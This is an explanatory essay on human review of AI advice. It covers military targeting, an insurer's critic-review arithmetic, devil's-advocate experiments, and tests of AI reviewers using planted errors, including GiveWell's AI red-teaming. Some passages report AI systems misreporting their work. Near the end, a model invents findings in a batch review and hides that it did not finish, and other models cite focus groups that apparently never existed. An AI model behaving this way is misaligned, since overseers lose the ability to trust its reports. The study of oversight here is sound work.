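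Witnesses discussed the general problem on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system, and that AI in Ukraine has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

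The witnesses are informed and the danger they describe is plausible, but they inferred it mainly from the pace. Confirming it would require the Pentagon to publish how long reviewers spent on targets, what they saw and how many recommendations they rejected. Similarly, Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent, precise recommendations may make operators too deferential, but they rely on general research on people's tendency to trust automation and give no figures for Central Command's operators.

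Some of the testimony concerned people more than machines. Mysyshyn observed that if commanders assume certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI won't correct the assumption. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that AI can help verify intelligence, but he made a similar point about the level of civilian harm that commanders decide to accept. A red team for targeting therefore has to question the commanders' rules as well as the software.

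It is also unclear who would receive an objection. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned staff from its programme to reduce civilian harm and had stopped funding the programme's data platform, and that the senior steering committee no longer met. Kane and Chaudhry write that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability of military AI one of its four pillars but named no office responsible for it. They do not oppose rapid adoption, and think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone sooner.

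### The military's case for speed

Slow decisions can also get people killed. A missile may arrive before a committee can meet, and a commander with one plan is worse off than one with five when the situation changes. The US Air Force tested AI planning tools in DASH, a series of experiments in which people and software worked on simulated battles.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the third experiment. Six industry teams and one Air Force team provided tools for American, Canadian and British operators, who planned sequences of actions such as a long-range strike or the relocation of aircraft. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

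That is a large gap, but it is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover this kind of scenario, which may have put the people at a disadvantage. The Air Force's statement doesn't give the number of plans or participants, or explain how judges decided which plans were viable. The operators were also making plans, not checking whether a building was a school, so the 97% doesn't measure how often an AI identifies a target correctly.

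The previous experiment better shows the load on a reviewer. The U.S. Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and no human team could find them all within the hour. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted official enthusiasm with a more measured assessment from an officer involved.

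In the third experiment, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen started out sceptical but came to trust the tools, describing their output as a "starting point" and in some cases "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been well placed, but it meant that she was building on the AI's plan instead of comparing it with one of her own. A red team whose members all did this would lose some of its independence.

A tool that speeds up planning can also free time for review. If it produces in one minute a plan that used to take 19, a commander could spend ten of the 18 minutes saved on red-teaming the plan and still finish sooner than before. The time for review disappears only if the organisation uses all of the saved time to produce more plans or more targets.

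### Review at that pace

When there are only minutes to review each target, a red team is most useful before the strikes begin. Over several days, six people could examine the method that produces the target list, including how old an image may be, which records show schools and hospitals, and what the system does when two sources disagree. Fixing one flaw in the method might remove dozens of bad targets. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Such boards would help with the next campaign, but too late to protect the people hit by the first strike.

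During the campaign, reviewers could spend the 14.4 minutes on a few lookups in sources that the AI didn't write. They would check when someone last confirmed what the building is for, and whether any map, website or recent image shows civilians using it. These checks resemble the insurer's flood-map rule, and a reviewer can do them without repeating the whole analysis. If the records are missing, the target would be put on hold. Comparing intended targets with what the strikes actually hit, as Feldstein proposes, would show whether the lookups work.

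The reviewer also needs the power to pause a strike without asking the officer who wants it. US policy requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but if a reviewer can only advise, the next target may arrive before anyone reads the advice. A pause would be absurd when the target is a missile already flying towards a ship, but waiting another fifteen minutes to strike a building that has stood for ten years will often make very little difference.

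## Presenting objections to the people who decide

The decision-maker still has to judge whether a reviewer's objection is right. A correct objection changes nothing if she ignores it, and a wrong one can lead her to reject good advice. In the insurer's example, the underwriter accepted 36 of 48 correct objections and 23 of 92 false alarms, and bad decisions fell from 80 to 67.

Suppose the insurer presents the same 140 objections more forcefully, with a warning symbol and a confident summary. The underwriter now accepts 42 of the correct objections and 46 of the false alarms. The insurer makes 84 bad decisions: 32 where nobody flagged the AI's error, 6 where she ignored a correct objection, and 46 where she overturned sound advice. That is more than it would make with no review, even though she corrects more of the AI's errors than before.

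A good way of presenting objections therefore has to lower reliance on wrong advice without lowering reliance on correct advice. Few will do this perfectly, so the insurer needs to know how much reliance on correct advice it can afford to lose. If the underwriter accepts a share *a* of the correct objections and a share *b* of the false alarms, the review reduces the number of bad decisions when 48*a* is greater than 92*b*, so she has to accept correct objections at nearly twice the rate of false ones. She did so at first (75% against 25%) but not after the insurer added the warning symbol (88% against 50%).

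Many experiments count only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. But counting only those cases leaves out the riverside houses, where the underwriter already wants to accept, the AI recommends the same, and an objection has to persuade her to change an answer she reached herself. The insurer should count cases like these separately.

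### An AI that argues with the group

An AI could take over the unpopular role of devil's advocate, which people can struggle to play convincingly, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with an AI devil's advocate, involving 350 people in 120 groups of two or three.

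Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in an online chat and then predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

In 24 control groups, people discussed the cases by themselves. The other 96 groups had a devil's advocate built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in one of four versions:

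| | Three short challenges at the start | Replies throughout the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Argues against the AI's prediction | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| Argues against the group's first majority | 23 groups | 17 groups |

The interactive version that argued against the AI raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations compared with the control groups (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). Each group's result was measured against the average for the same case. Since each decision was either right or wrong, this gain is probably at most 7 percentage points, or about one extra correct decision in 15.

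That result could easily be a fluke. Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control groups. Even if none had any effect, the chance of getting at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 could be as high as 20%.

No version significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. A real reduction may have gone undetected, because each group received wrong advice on only three or four of its eight cases on average. Groups that got three challenges to the AI's prediction at the start seemed, if anything, to follow correct advice more often (p = 0.062). Perhaps the challenges led some people to examine the prediction and conclude that it was right.

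Chiang and colleagues also gave the AI a deliberate blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. In the group tasks, the AI was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The interactive advocate helped mainly with the others, whose cases resembled the training data, but the benefit was not statistically significant in those cases alone (p = 0.069).

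The advocate had the details of each case and the AI's prediction, but no information about what the training data lacked. Chiang and colleagues suggest that supplying this information might help. An insurer could tell its critic that the system learned from ten dry years, though someone would first have to realise that those years were unusually dry.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Some participants ignored the advocate when it repeated itself, and others mocked it for asking about facts that weren't in the file. A current model would probably repeat itself and ask such questions less often, but it might also argue more convincingly when it was wrong, so repeating the experiment could produce better or worse results.

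### Feeling better and deciding better

Groups with the interactive advocate against the AI had the highest accuracy, but their members felt the least successful. They rated their own performance at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the groups that received challenges to the AI only at the start. They also found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did (3.8 compared with 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. An insurer that asked its underwriters whether they liked the advocate might therefore drop it even though it was helping them.

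*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with unequal power. The study put 48 people into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, although everyone ultimately received the same pay. Each group made two business decisions, one without the AI and one with it, choosing an employee to promote or a company to work with. The advocate, built on GPT-4o, offered a counterargument after about every eight messages.

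Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and from 4.1 to 5.0 among juniors. Satisfaction with the process also rose, but psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt to speak up, did not change significantly. One junior said the AI showed that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

Lee and colleagues measured how people felt but not how well they decided. Their measure of "decision outcome quality" consists of participants' own ratings, and the tasks had no correct answer to compare with the groups' choices. The AI also gave no recommendation, so the study can't show whether the advocate lowered reliance on wrong advice.

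Still, the junior's remark suggests that a new underwriter who has noticed a missing flood survey may find it easier to mention once the critic has raised it. The insurer could check this by having everyone record their doubts privately before the discussion, then counting how many of those doubts each person voices with and without the critic.

### When to show an objection

The advocates in both experiments objected to everything. In the insurer's terms, an advocate that always argues against the AI has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100% each. Its objection doesn't help the underwriter judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong, so any benefit has to come from making her think harder.

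Thinking harder may help most when people would otherwise have accepted the advice without much thought. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested showing objections only to people who reported high trust in the AI. In each version of the experiment, 30 laypeople with degrees answered school science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed invented patients.

Every participant worked through 30 problems. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and could change their own answer. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

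Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted how they responded when it disagreed with them. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher levels.

When a person's trust in the AI was below 5, Srinivasan and Thomason showed a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. When it was above 8, they showed one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Both worked better than showing only the answer and the AI's confidence. Among people with high trust, the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. They also reduced the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance, so the benefit outweighed any increase in people rejecting correct advice.

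The researchers repeated the science test with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group:

| | Answer and confidence only | Explanation adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: rejected correct advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: accepted wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: final answer right | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These results come closer to passing the test than those of Chiang and colleagues. But the researchers left out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, which people almost always kept, when they calculated over-reliance and under-reliance. Their experiments therefore can't show whether an objection would make an underwriter reconsider her earlier decision to accept a riverside house.

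Showing the opposing reasons every time worked less well. When the AI overstated its confidence, people who trusted it highly did worse if they always saw opposing reasons than if they never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine opposing reasons less closely when they always appear. False alarms from other automated aids similarly often cause people to stop using the aid, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

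The insurer should still show its critic's findings to an underwriter who already distrusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write reasons against every possible answer, right or wrong, whereas the insurer's critic flags only 140 of 1,000 recommendations, and a third of those are wrong. If the critic finds that a stated burglar alarm doesn't exist, the underwriter needs to know, whether or not she trusts the AI. Adapting to her level of trust makes more sense for general prompts to think again than for specific faults.

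A delay may have some of the same effect. In one version of the science test, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could respond. Over-reliance fell, although they received no new information. When trust was low, the researchers instead showed a message that the AI was thinking, which made little difference. Adding a short pause before "accept" would cost an insurer much less than building a critic, but people would still need another way to learn about the river.

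Adapting to people's trust would also be hard at work. The participants learned the correct answer within seconds, while an underwriter may wait years for a claim. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, but none reliably spotted very low or very high trust, so the insurer would have to keep asking its underwriters how much they trust the AI. High trust isn't always a mistake, since the AI may be much better at the job than the person.

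None of these experiments compared showing objections before the AI's recommendation with showing them after it. In all three, people made a first judgement on their own or, in Lee's groups, received no recommendation. With blind-first review, it seems sensible to show the underwriter the recommendation and any objection together. If the objection arrives later, she may already have accepted the advice and be reluctant to reopen the file.

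The insurer must also decide what she sees when the critic raises no objection. *Trusting the Tool* describes *errors of omission*, in which people miss problems that an automated aid did not flag. A green tick on the other 860 files, 32 of which contain errors, could lead her to read them less carefully. A safer label would be "The critic checked the documents against the application and did not check flood risk", though these experiments didn't test such labels.

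### How many to show

If one critic helps, the insurer might also want to show the opinions of five. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They first predicted alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and could change their answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and people alone were right on about 64%.

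Three advisers led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

When the five advisers split four to one, people's final answers were more accurate than their first answers on all three tasks. Accuracy didn't change significantly on any task when the advisers split three to two, so people had read five explanations for no detectable benefit. With that split, they also became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks.

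The panels of three show what disagreement did to reliance. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from that of most advisers:

| Task | Adopted a correct majority's answer: all three agreed | Adopted a correct majority's answer: two to one | Rejected a wrong majority's answer: all three agreed | Rejected a wrong majority's answer: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
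| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

With a dissenting adviser, people relied much less on wrong advice, as an insurer would want, but they also rejected far more correct advice. On the income task, over-reliance fell from 79% to 40%, while under-reliance rose from 10% to 54%. By the insurer's test, the dissent only partly succeeded, because the increase in rejected correct advice offset much of the benefit.

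The dissent may not have caused all of this. Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of advisers at random, but whether the advisers agreed depended on the case. They probably disagreed more often on hard cases, where people may have had other reasons for keeping their own answer. A firmer test would be to give different people the same case, some with the dissent and some without it.

An objection can also encourage someone who is already wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AIs. Overall, they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, but they missed 64.5% when one AI confirmed their wrong answer. At the insurer, an underwriter who wants to decline a good customer could take one of the critic's 92 false alarms as confirmation.

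Agreement among several AIs can also mislead people. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants said they had changed their answers because a majority seemed more likely to be right. But three critics trained on the same dry years would share a blind spot, so their approval of a riverside house would make the underwriter more confident without giving her any more evidence.

The experiment tested the number of advisers, each giving a full answer. It did not test how many objections one critic should list, so Slack's limit of three has no measured basis. The insurer could start with the objection most likely to change the decision and put the rest behind a link. When two critics disagree about a fact, someone should look it up before asking the underwriter to choose between them.

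### Whether to name the source

An objection to a riverside house might come from a flood map, the system's own model, another company's model or a flood engineer. Those sources deserve different weight, which is a good reason to name them. None of the experiments compared objections that named their source with objections that didn't.

The objections came from different sources. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate powered by a language model would join the chat, and marked its messages with a red skull. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI included reasons for doubt in its own advice, giving an answer followed by "but it is possible that...". The tasks and participants differed too much to show which source worked better.

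In a related test, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style. Accuracy and reliance didn't change significantly on any task. People on the income task felt more in charge of their decisions, but one participant complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy". The insurer therefore has little reason to give its critic a human persona.

Naming the source could make people discount a good objection, as they may with an assigned human devil's advocate. The underwriter could judge the objection better if the screen also showed the critic's record, for example "about one in three of this critic's flags has been right". The insurer would need separate figures for each kind of objection, since a critic that is usually right about contradictory documents may be poor at judging roofs.

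Hiding the source to make an objection more persuasive would be a mistake, because the underwriter would lose a reason to doubt the false alarms, which make up two-thirds of the flags.

### Whether to require a written answer

The insurer already plans to require a written answer to every flag, but none of these experiments tested whether that improves decisions.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 21 people, most of them experienced investors, adjusted a portfolio in a simulated market. Each person used two AI assistants, in random order. One asked people to write down what they planned to trade and why, then inserted comments on gaps in their reasoning. The other recommended trades.

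When people wrote their reasons first, 23% of their trades differed from their original plan. When the AI gave direct recommendations, 45% of their trades came from the AI. These figures measure different things, so they don't prove that writing made people more independent. Portfolios were somewhat more evenly spread across countries with the writing assistant, and slightly more so across industries with the recommending one. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, which was sensible with 21 people, and did not measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

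Writing also took time. People spent 17.5 minutes on the task with the writing assistant, including 8.4 minutes of writing, compared with 8.6 minutes with the other assistant. At 8.4 minutes each, answering the insurer's 140 flags would take almost 20 hours. A reply to a single objection should be shorter than a plan for a whole portfolio, but an underwriter with a queue of files may start pasting in the same sentence each time.

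The design of the form can also bias her answer. She will probably accept more of the 92 false alarms if rejecting an objection takes a paragraph and accepting it takes one click, and dismiss more of the 48 correct objections if only acceptance needs a paragraph. Whether she accepts or rejects an objection, the insurer should ask for one sentence on what settled the question and the document that supports it. When no document settles it, as with a riverside house that has no flood survey, she should be able to answer "not yet known" and order the survey before she decides.

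## Testing the review and counting its cost

The insurer has chosen its reviewers and decided how underwriters will see their objections. It still doesn't know whether the review will lead to fewer bad decisions, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Testing the review on old files can help answer both questions before the insurer uses it on live applications.

### Start with old cases

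The insurer can reuse the old applications with known right answers that it collected to look for shared errors. It needs sound recommendations, not just wrong ones, so that it can measure false alarms.

The old files may contain few natural errors. If they contain only ten and the reviewer catches nine, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98% (95% interval). The insurer can narrow that range by adding as many planted errors as it needs.

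A mistake in the answer key can look like a weakness in the reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of computer chip designs. At first, most of them seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. All the apparent misses came from three faulty test items, and nine of the 12 models missed nothing on the remaining items. Before paying to fix a weakness, the insurer should therefore recheck the files that nearly every reviewer appeared to get wrong.

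### Plant errors of several kinds

A reviewer can be good at finding one kind of error and poor at another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used 357 errors planted in 30 papers, covering four kinds of error, each at three levels from subtle to blatant. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18% of the errors about what cited papers had found.

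The errors should also resemble mistakes that people in the trade have seen. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), finance experts described common errors in real documents, and a language model then produced variations to suit each document. Contracts got conflicting clauses, for example, and research reports got wrong units and dates. The insurer's underwriters could start with these:

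| Kind of error | What the insurer changes |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The survey describes a flat roof and the application a pitched one |
| Unsupported fact | The recommendation cites a burglar alarm that the file never mentions |
| Wrong number | The recommendation swaps two digits in the sum insured |
| Overstated claim | "No claims on file" becomes "has never made a claim" |
| Omission | The flood survey disappears from the file |

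Planting an error in the recommendation tests only the reviewer, while changing the file also tests the system. The system may detect the change and recommend correctly, which leaves the reviewer no error to catch.

Omissions, such as a missing flood survey, deserve a large share of the test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions, including the removal of one paper's statement that it reported every measure taken.

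The critic's instructions can greatly affect how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning. They caught 31% with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the possible kinds of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of the sound chains. If all 80 of the insurer's errors were omissions, switching from the prompt that lists error types to the one aimed at omissions would catch about nine more errors and wrongly flag another 276 sound recommendations.

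### Why planted errors can be easier to find

*RTLReviewBench* compared real and planted bugs in the same 42 designs. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted bugs were probably easier to catch because they often change a single visible symbol, whereas a language model's own bugs sit inside plausible-looking code. The reviewers also rejected about 22% of the correct designs, so false alarms were a bigger problem than misses for both kinds of bug.

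Planting an error can also leave traces. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used contradictions that a language model inserted into papers, and warns that unnatural wording may make them easier to spot. When people rated 50 of them, they gave lower marks for flow. The insurer can reduce this problem by carrying each change through the document. If the first page of a survey now describes a flat roof, the third page shouldn't mention loose tiles near the ridge.

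A more serious limit is that people only plant errors they can think of. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models found the errors easily, and he needed several attempts to make it harder. Underwriters who learned the trade during ten years without floods will plant bad wiring and alarms that don't exist, and the reviewer may catch all of these while missing the flood risk to every riverside house. To test whether the reviewer notices flood risk, the insurer could use another insurer's files on houses that later flooded, with the flood surveys removed.

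*FLAWS* (2025) made its planted errors harder to find by using a language model to discard any that the model predicted a reviewer would find more than about 20% of the time. The remaining errors can help to compare two reviewers, but the catch rate depends on how strict the filter was, so the insurer can't use it to estimate what share of its ordinary errors a reviewer will catch.

Some reviewers fail even on crude errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a model checked facts that people had copied from ten sources. The researchers had added deliberate mistakes. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped between rows or columns. It also cited page numbers as the source for two pieces of random text. A poor score on planted errors is therefore a good reason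 to reject a reviewer, but a high score only shows that the reviewer is worth testing on natural errors. The insurer should report the catch rates for planted and natural errors separately.

### Hide which files are altered

Reviewers who know that a file contains a mistake will look harder. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used four copies of each paper, one of them unaltered, so the researchers could see what each system objected to when there was no planted mistake. The insurer can do the same if a different person, or a fresh session of the critic, reads each copy. Altered files should also be about as rare as errors in ordinary work, since human reviewers will become suspicious if half the files are wrong.

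Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not when. If it plants errors among live applications, someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the altered files and retrieve them before any letter goes out.

The test must also match how the insurer will use the critic. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find absurd statements that they had planted in documents. It found 50% when it read one document at a time and 2.8% when it read a large batch. It invented findings in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, and didn't report that it had failed to finish. An insurer that tests its critic on single files and then gives it 200 at once won't know its catch rate for the batch.

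Scoring the flags takes some judgement because, as Song notes, a document can have errors besides the planted ones, so a flag that matches no planted error may still be right. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid. At the insurer, an underwriter should judge a sample of the unmatched flags without knowing which reviewer raised them.

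A strict count can also be unfair to a reviewer that reports only the most important problems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) suggests this is why two systems that gave only five to ten comments per paper scored poorly. If the insurer limits its critic to one objection per file, it should count how often that objection would have corrected the decision.

### Compare with other uses of the money

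The insurer should now run the same files through three arrangements: the system alone, the system with its reviewer, and the system with something else that costs as much as the reviewer. It should run each arrangement several times, because a language model's answers vary.

Tests usually leave out the third arrangement, as Roy and Singh's did. It could be a stronger model, better instructions or a second attempt by the system's own model.

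*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tests Skepthical, its authors' own reviewer, which combines models from three companies with tools for checking sums and citations. Skepthical caught 70.6% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while GPT-5.5 alone caught 61.3% with very long instructions and 68.9% with a concise version. The gap between Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with the concise instructions could easily be chance. The paper acknowledges that Skepthical wasn't compared with a group of models of equal cost.

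Cost per error caught can also mislead. In Litvak's test, the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for the leading general-purpose models. Adding it to the best single model caught more additional errors than adding any other system. But all the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding Refine.ink and another commercial tool raised the total only to 93. Refine.ink's ten reviews cost about $500, so even if it found both extra errors, each cost about $250 to catch. That could still be worth paying to catch an error that would leave someone with a flooded house, but $8.77 is the wrong figure to use when deciding whether to add Refine.ink to the general-purpose models.

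If the underwriter takes six minutes to review each of the critic's 140 flags, she needs 14 hours. In that time, she could instead read 42 randomly chosen files carefully, at 20 minutes each. At the usual error rate, those files would contain three or four wrong recommendations. In the first example, the critic's flags led her to correct 36 wrong recommendations and overturn 23 sound ones, a net gain of 13, so reviewing the flags was the better use of her time.

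The results have to include those 23 harmful corrections, so the insurer should compare the decision on each file with and without the review and count both the helpful and the harmful changes. If the review made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 23 would still occur about 12% of the time. Even a test on 1,000 files may therefore not show convincingly that the review helps. The insurer also has to decide how many good customers it would turn away to avoid insuring one house that floods.

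### What happens when errors are rare

Suppose the insurer finds a better reviewer, which catches 87.5% of wrong recommendations and flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 recommendations, both when 80 are wrong and when the system has improved and only 10 are wrong. As in the first example, the underwriter accepts 75% of the correct objections and 25% of the false alarms.

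| | 80 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 70 | about 9 |
| False alarms | 92 | 99 |
| Precision | 43% | about 8% |
| Bad decisions without review | 80 | 10 |
| Bad decisions with review | about 51 | about 28 |

The second column has slightly more false alarms because there are more sound recommendations to flag. The review prevents more than a third of the bad decisions when there are 80 errors, but nearly triples the number of bad decisions when there are 10.

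The underwriter now reads about 12 flags for every real error. If she dismissed them all unread, she would be right 92% of the time, so she might start doing that, but she would miss the nine correct flags. Telling her to take the flags more seriously could do even more damage, because accepting flags would do more good than harm only if she accepted correct ones at more than 11 times the rate of false ones.

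*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports the same problem with language models that checked formal versions of maths problems for mistakes. The models found most of the errors, but so many of their flags were false alarms that people had to filter them.

One remedy is to check each flag again before it reaches the underwriter. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) quotes a similar rule from the World Health Organization. Countries where fewer than 5% of people have HIV should require three consecutive positive tests for a diagnosis, and other countries should require two. If a second, equally skilled reviewer checked the insurer's 108 or so flags, about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones would remain, and precision would return to about 44%.

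That calculation assumes the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. The second check also loses one of the nine errors the first reviewer caught, so it makes more sense where false alarms cause serious problems than where a missed error could kill someone.

### GiveWell's AI critics

GiveWell researches health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to those it considers most cost-effective. Between May and September 2025, it had AI models criticise its research. The roles were the reverse of the insurer's, with AI reviewing analysis that people had written.

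The trial covered six areas of grantmaking: water chlorination, malnutrition treatment, syphilis screening, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and bed nets. For each, an AI wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature. A model then received the summary and GiveWell's documents, with instructions to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether GiveWell had already dealt with each, and select the best 15. Staff reviewed the results.

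Staff discarded about 85% of the criticisms because they were based on misunderstandings of the work or wouldn't have affected its conclusions. By December 2025, staff guessed that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, but they hadn't repeated the test systematically. The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, including an hour to sort the output.

Low precision was tolerable because each report supports decisions about a lot of money and staff had only about 15 criticisms to read. The lists for the six areas contain 17 criticisms worth pursuing in total. Six of these were new to GiveWell, or roughly one new idea for every 75 minutes. An insurer that spent 75 minutes on each of 1,000 applications would need 1,250 hours.

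In one of the new criticisms, the AI pointed out that floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and claimed that none of the trials behind GiveWell's mortality estimate had taken place in a year of severe floods. GiveWell hadn't verified the claim about the trials, but thought the question worth investigating. An AI that has read different material can apparently ask whether the evidence leaves out flood years.

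The models were much less reliable on details. One raised a plausible worry about piped water but supported it by citing focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that appear never to have existed. The models also gave numerical estimates without a sound basis, such as a 15% to 25% fall in cost-effectiveness. GiveWell suspects that they couldn't work properly with its large spreadsheets.

The AI helped most where GiveWell had read little. On syphilis, it found studies that were new to the staff, but it rarely added anything on bed nets, which GiveWell had researched for years. The benefit came largely from literature that the first analysis had left out, which fits what the insurer found about evidence from outside the file.

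GiveWell took some reassurance from the other 11 criticisms, because its staff had already thought of them but hadn't included them in the documents. A reader suggested that the models might have learned them from GiveWell's public writing, but GiveWell replied that it hadn't published them. These known concerns work rather like planted errors, but GiveWell doesn't say how many the AI missed, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. The malaria drug programme offered a good chance to measure it, since a human red team was examining that programme at the same time.

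### The missing comparison with human research

GiveWell also posted its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for criticism. One commenter asked whether GiveWell had measured the effort of managing and sifting the output, and argued that the fair comparison was with what researchers would find if they spent the same time on the literature.

Brendan Phillips, replying for GiveWell, said it hadn't made that comparison rigorously. He thought the AI was worth using in areas GiveWell had researched less, such as syphilis and family planning, but not for bed nets or vaccinations. He expected a first pass by an AI to be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. That's a sensible working judgement, but it doesn't answer the commenter, because someone who spent 75 minutes searching for syphilis studies might have found the same ones the AI did.

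An outside developer reported a better-looking result in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*. The developer built a chain of AI agents to criticise the chlorination research, including one to check citations and another to run calculations on GiveWell's spreadsheet. Of 31 criticisms, 28 (about 90%) passed the developer's own AI checks, whereas GiveWell's 15% reflects what its researchers thought worth pursuing. The developer admits that the checks may have been too lenient. Another reader pointed out that the new system used Claude and GiveWell's had used GPT, so the change of model could explain the improvement.

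Phillips replied that GiveWell had by then built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the first, though he gave no figures. GiveWell's latest update, a podcast recorded on 21 August 2026, is more cautious. GiveWell described an AI checker that, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models and saves staff some tedious work, but reported "more limited success" with using AI to criticise its research. The difference makes sense because a wrong formula is easier to confirm than a doubt about whether old trials still apply.

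### What the review record should contain

An outsider can't judge the insurer's review from its precision or from a few impressive catches. The insurer should publish, or at least give its auditor, enough to recalculate the main figures. For the first example, the record might look like this once the insurer has checked the disputed files:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 |
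| Objections accepted | 59, of which 36 were correct |
| Objections overruled | 81, of which 12 were correct |
| Unflagged files re-examined | 100 of 860, chosen at random |
| Errors missed by both system and reviewer | 4 in that sample |
| Staff time | 14 hours on flags, 33 hours on the sample |

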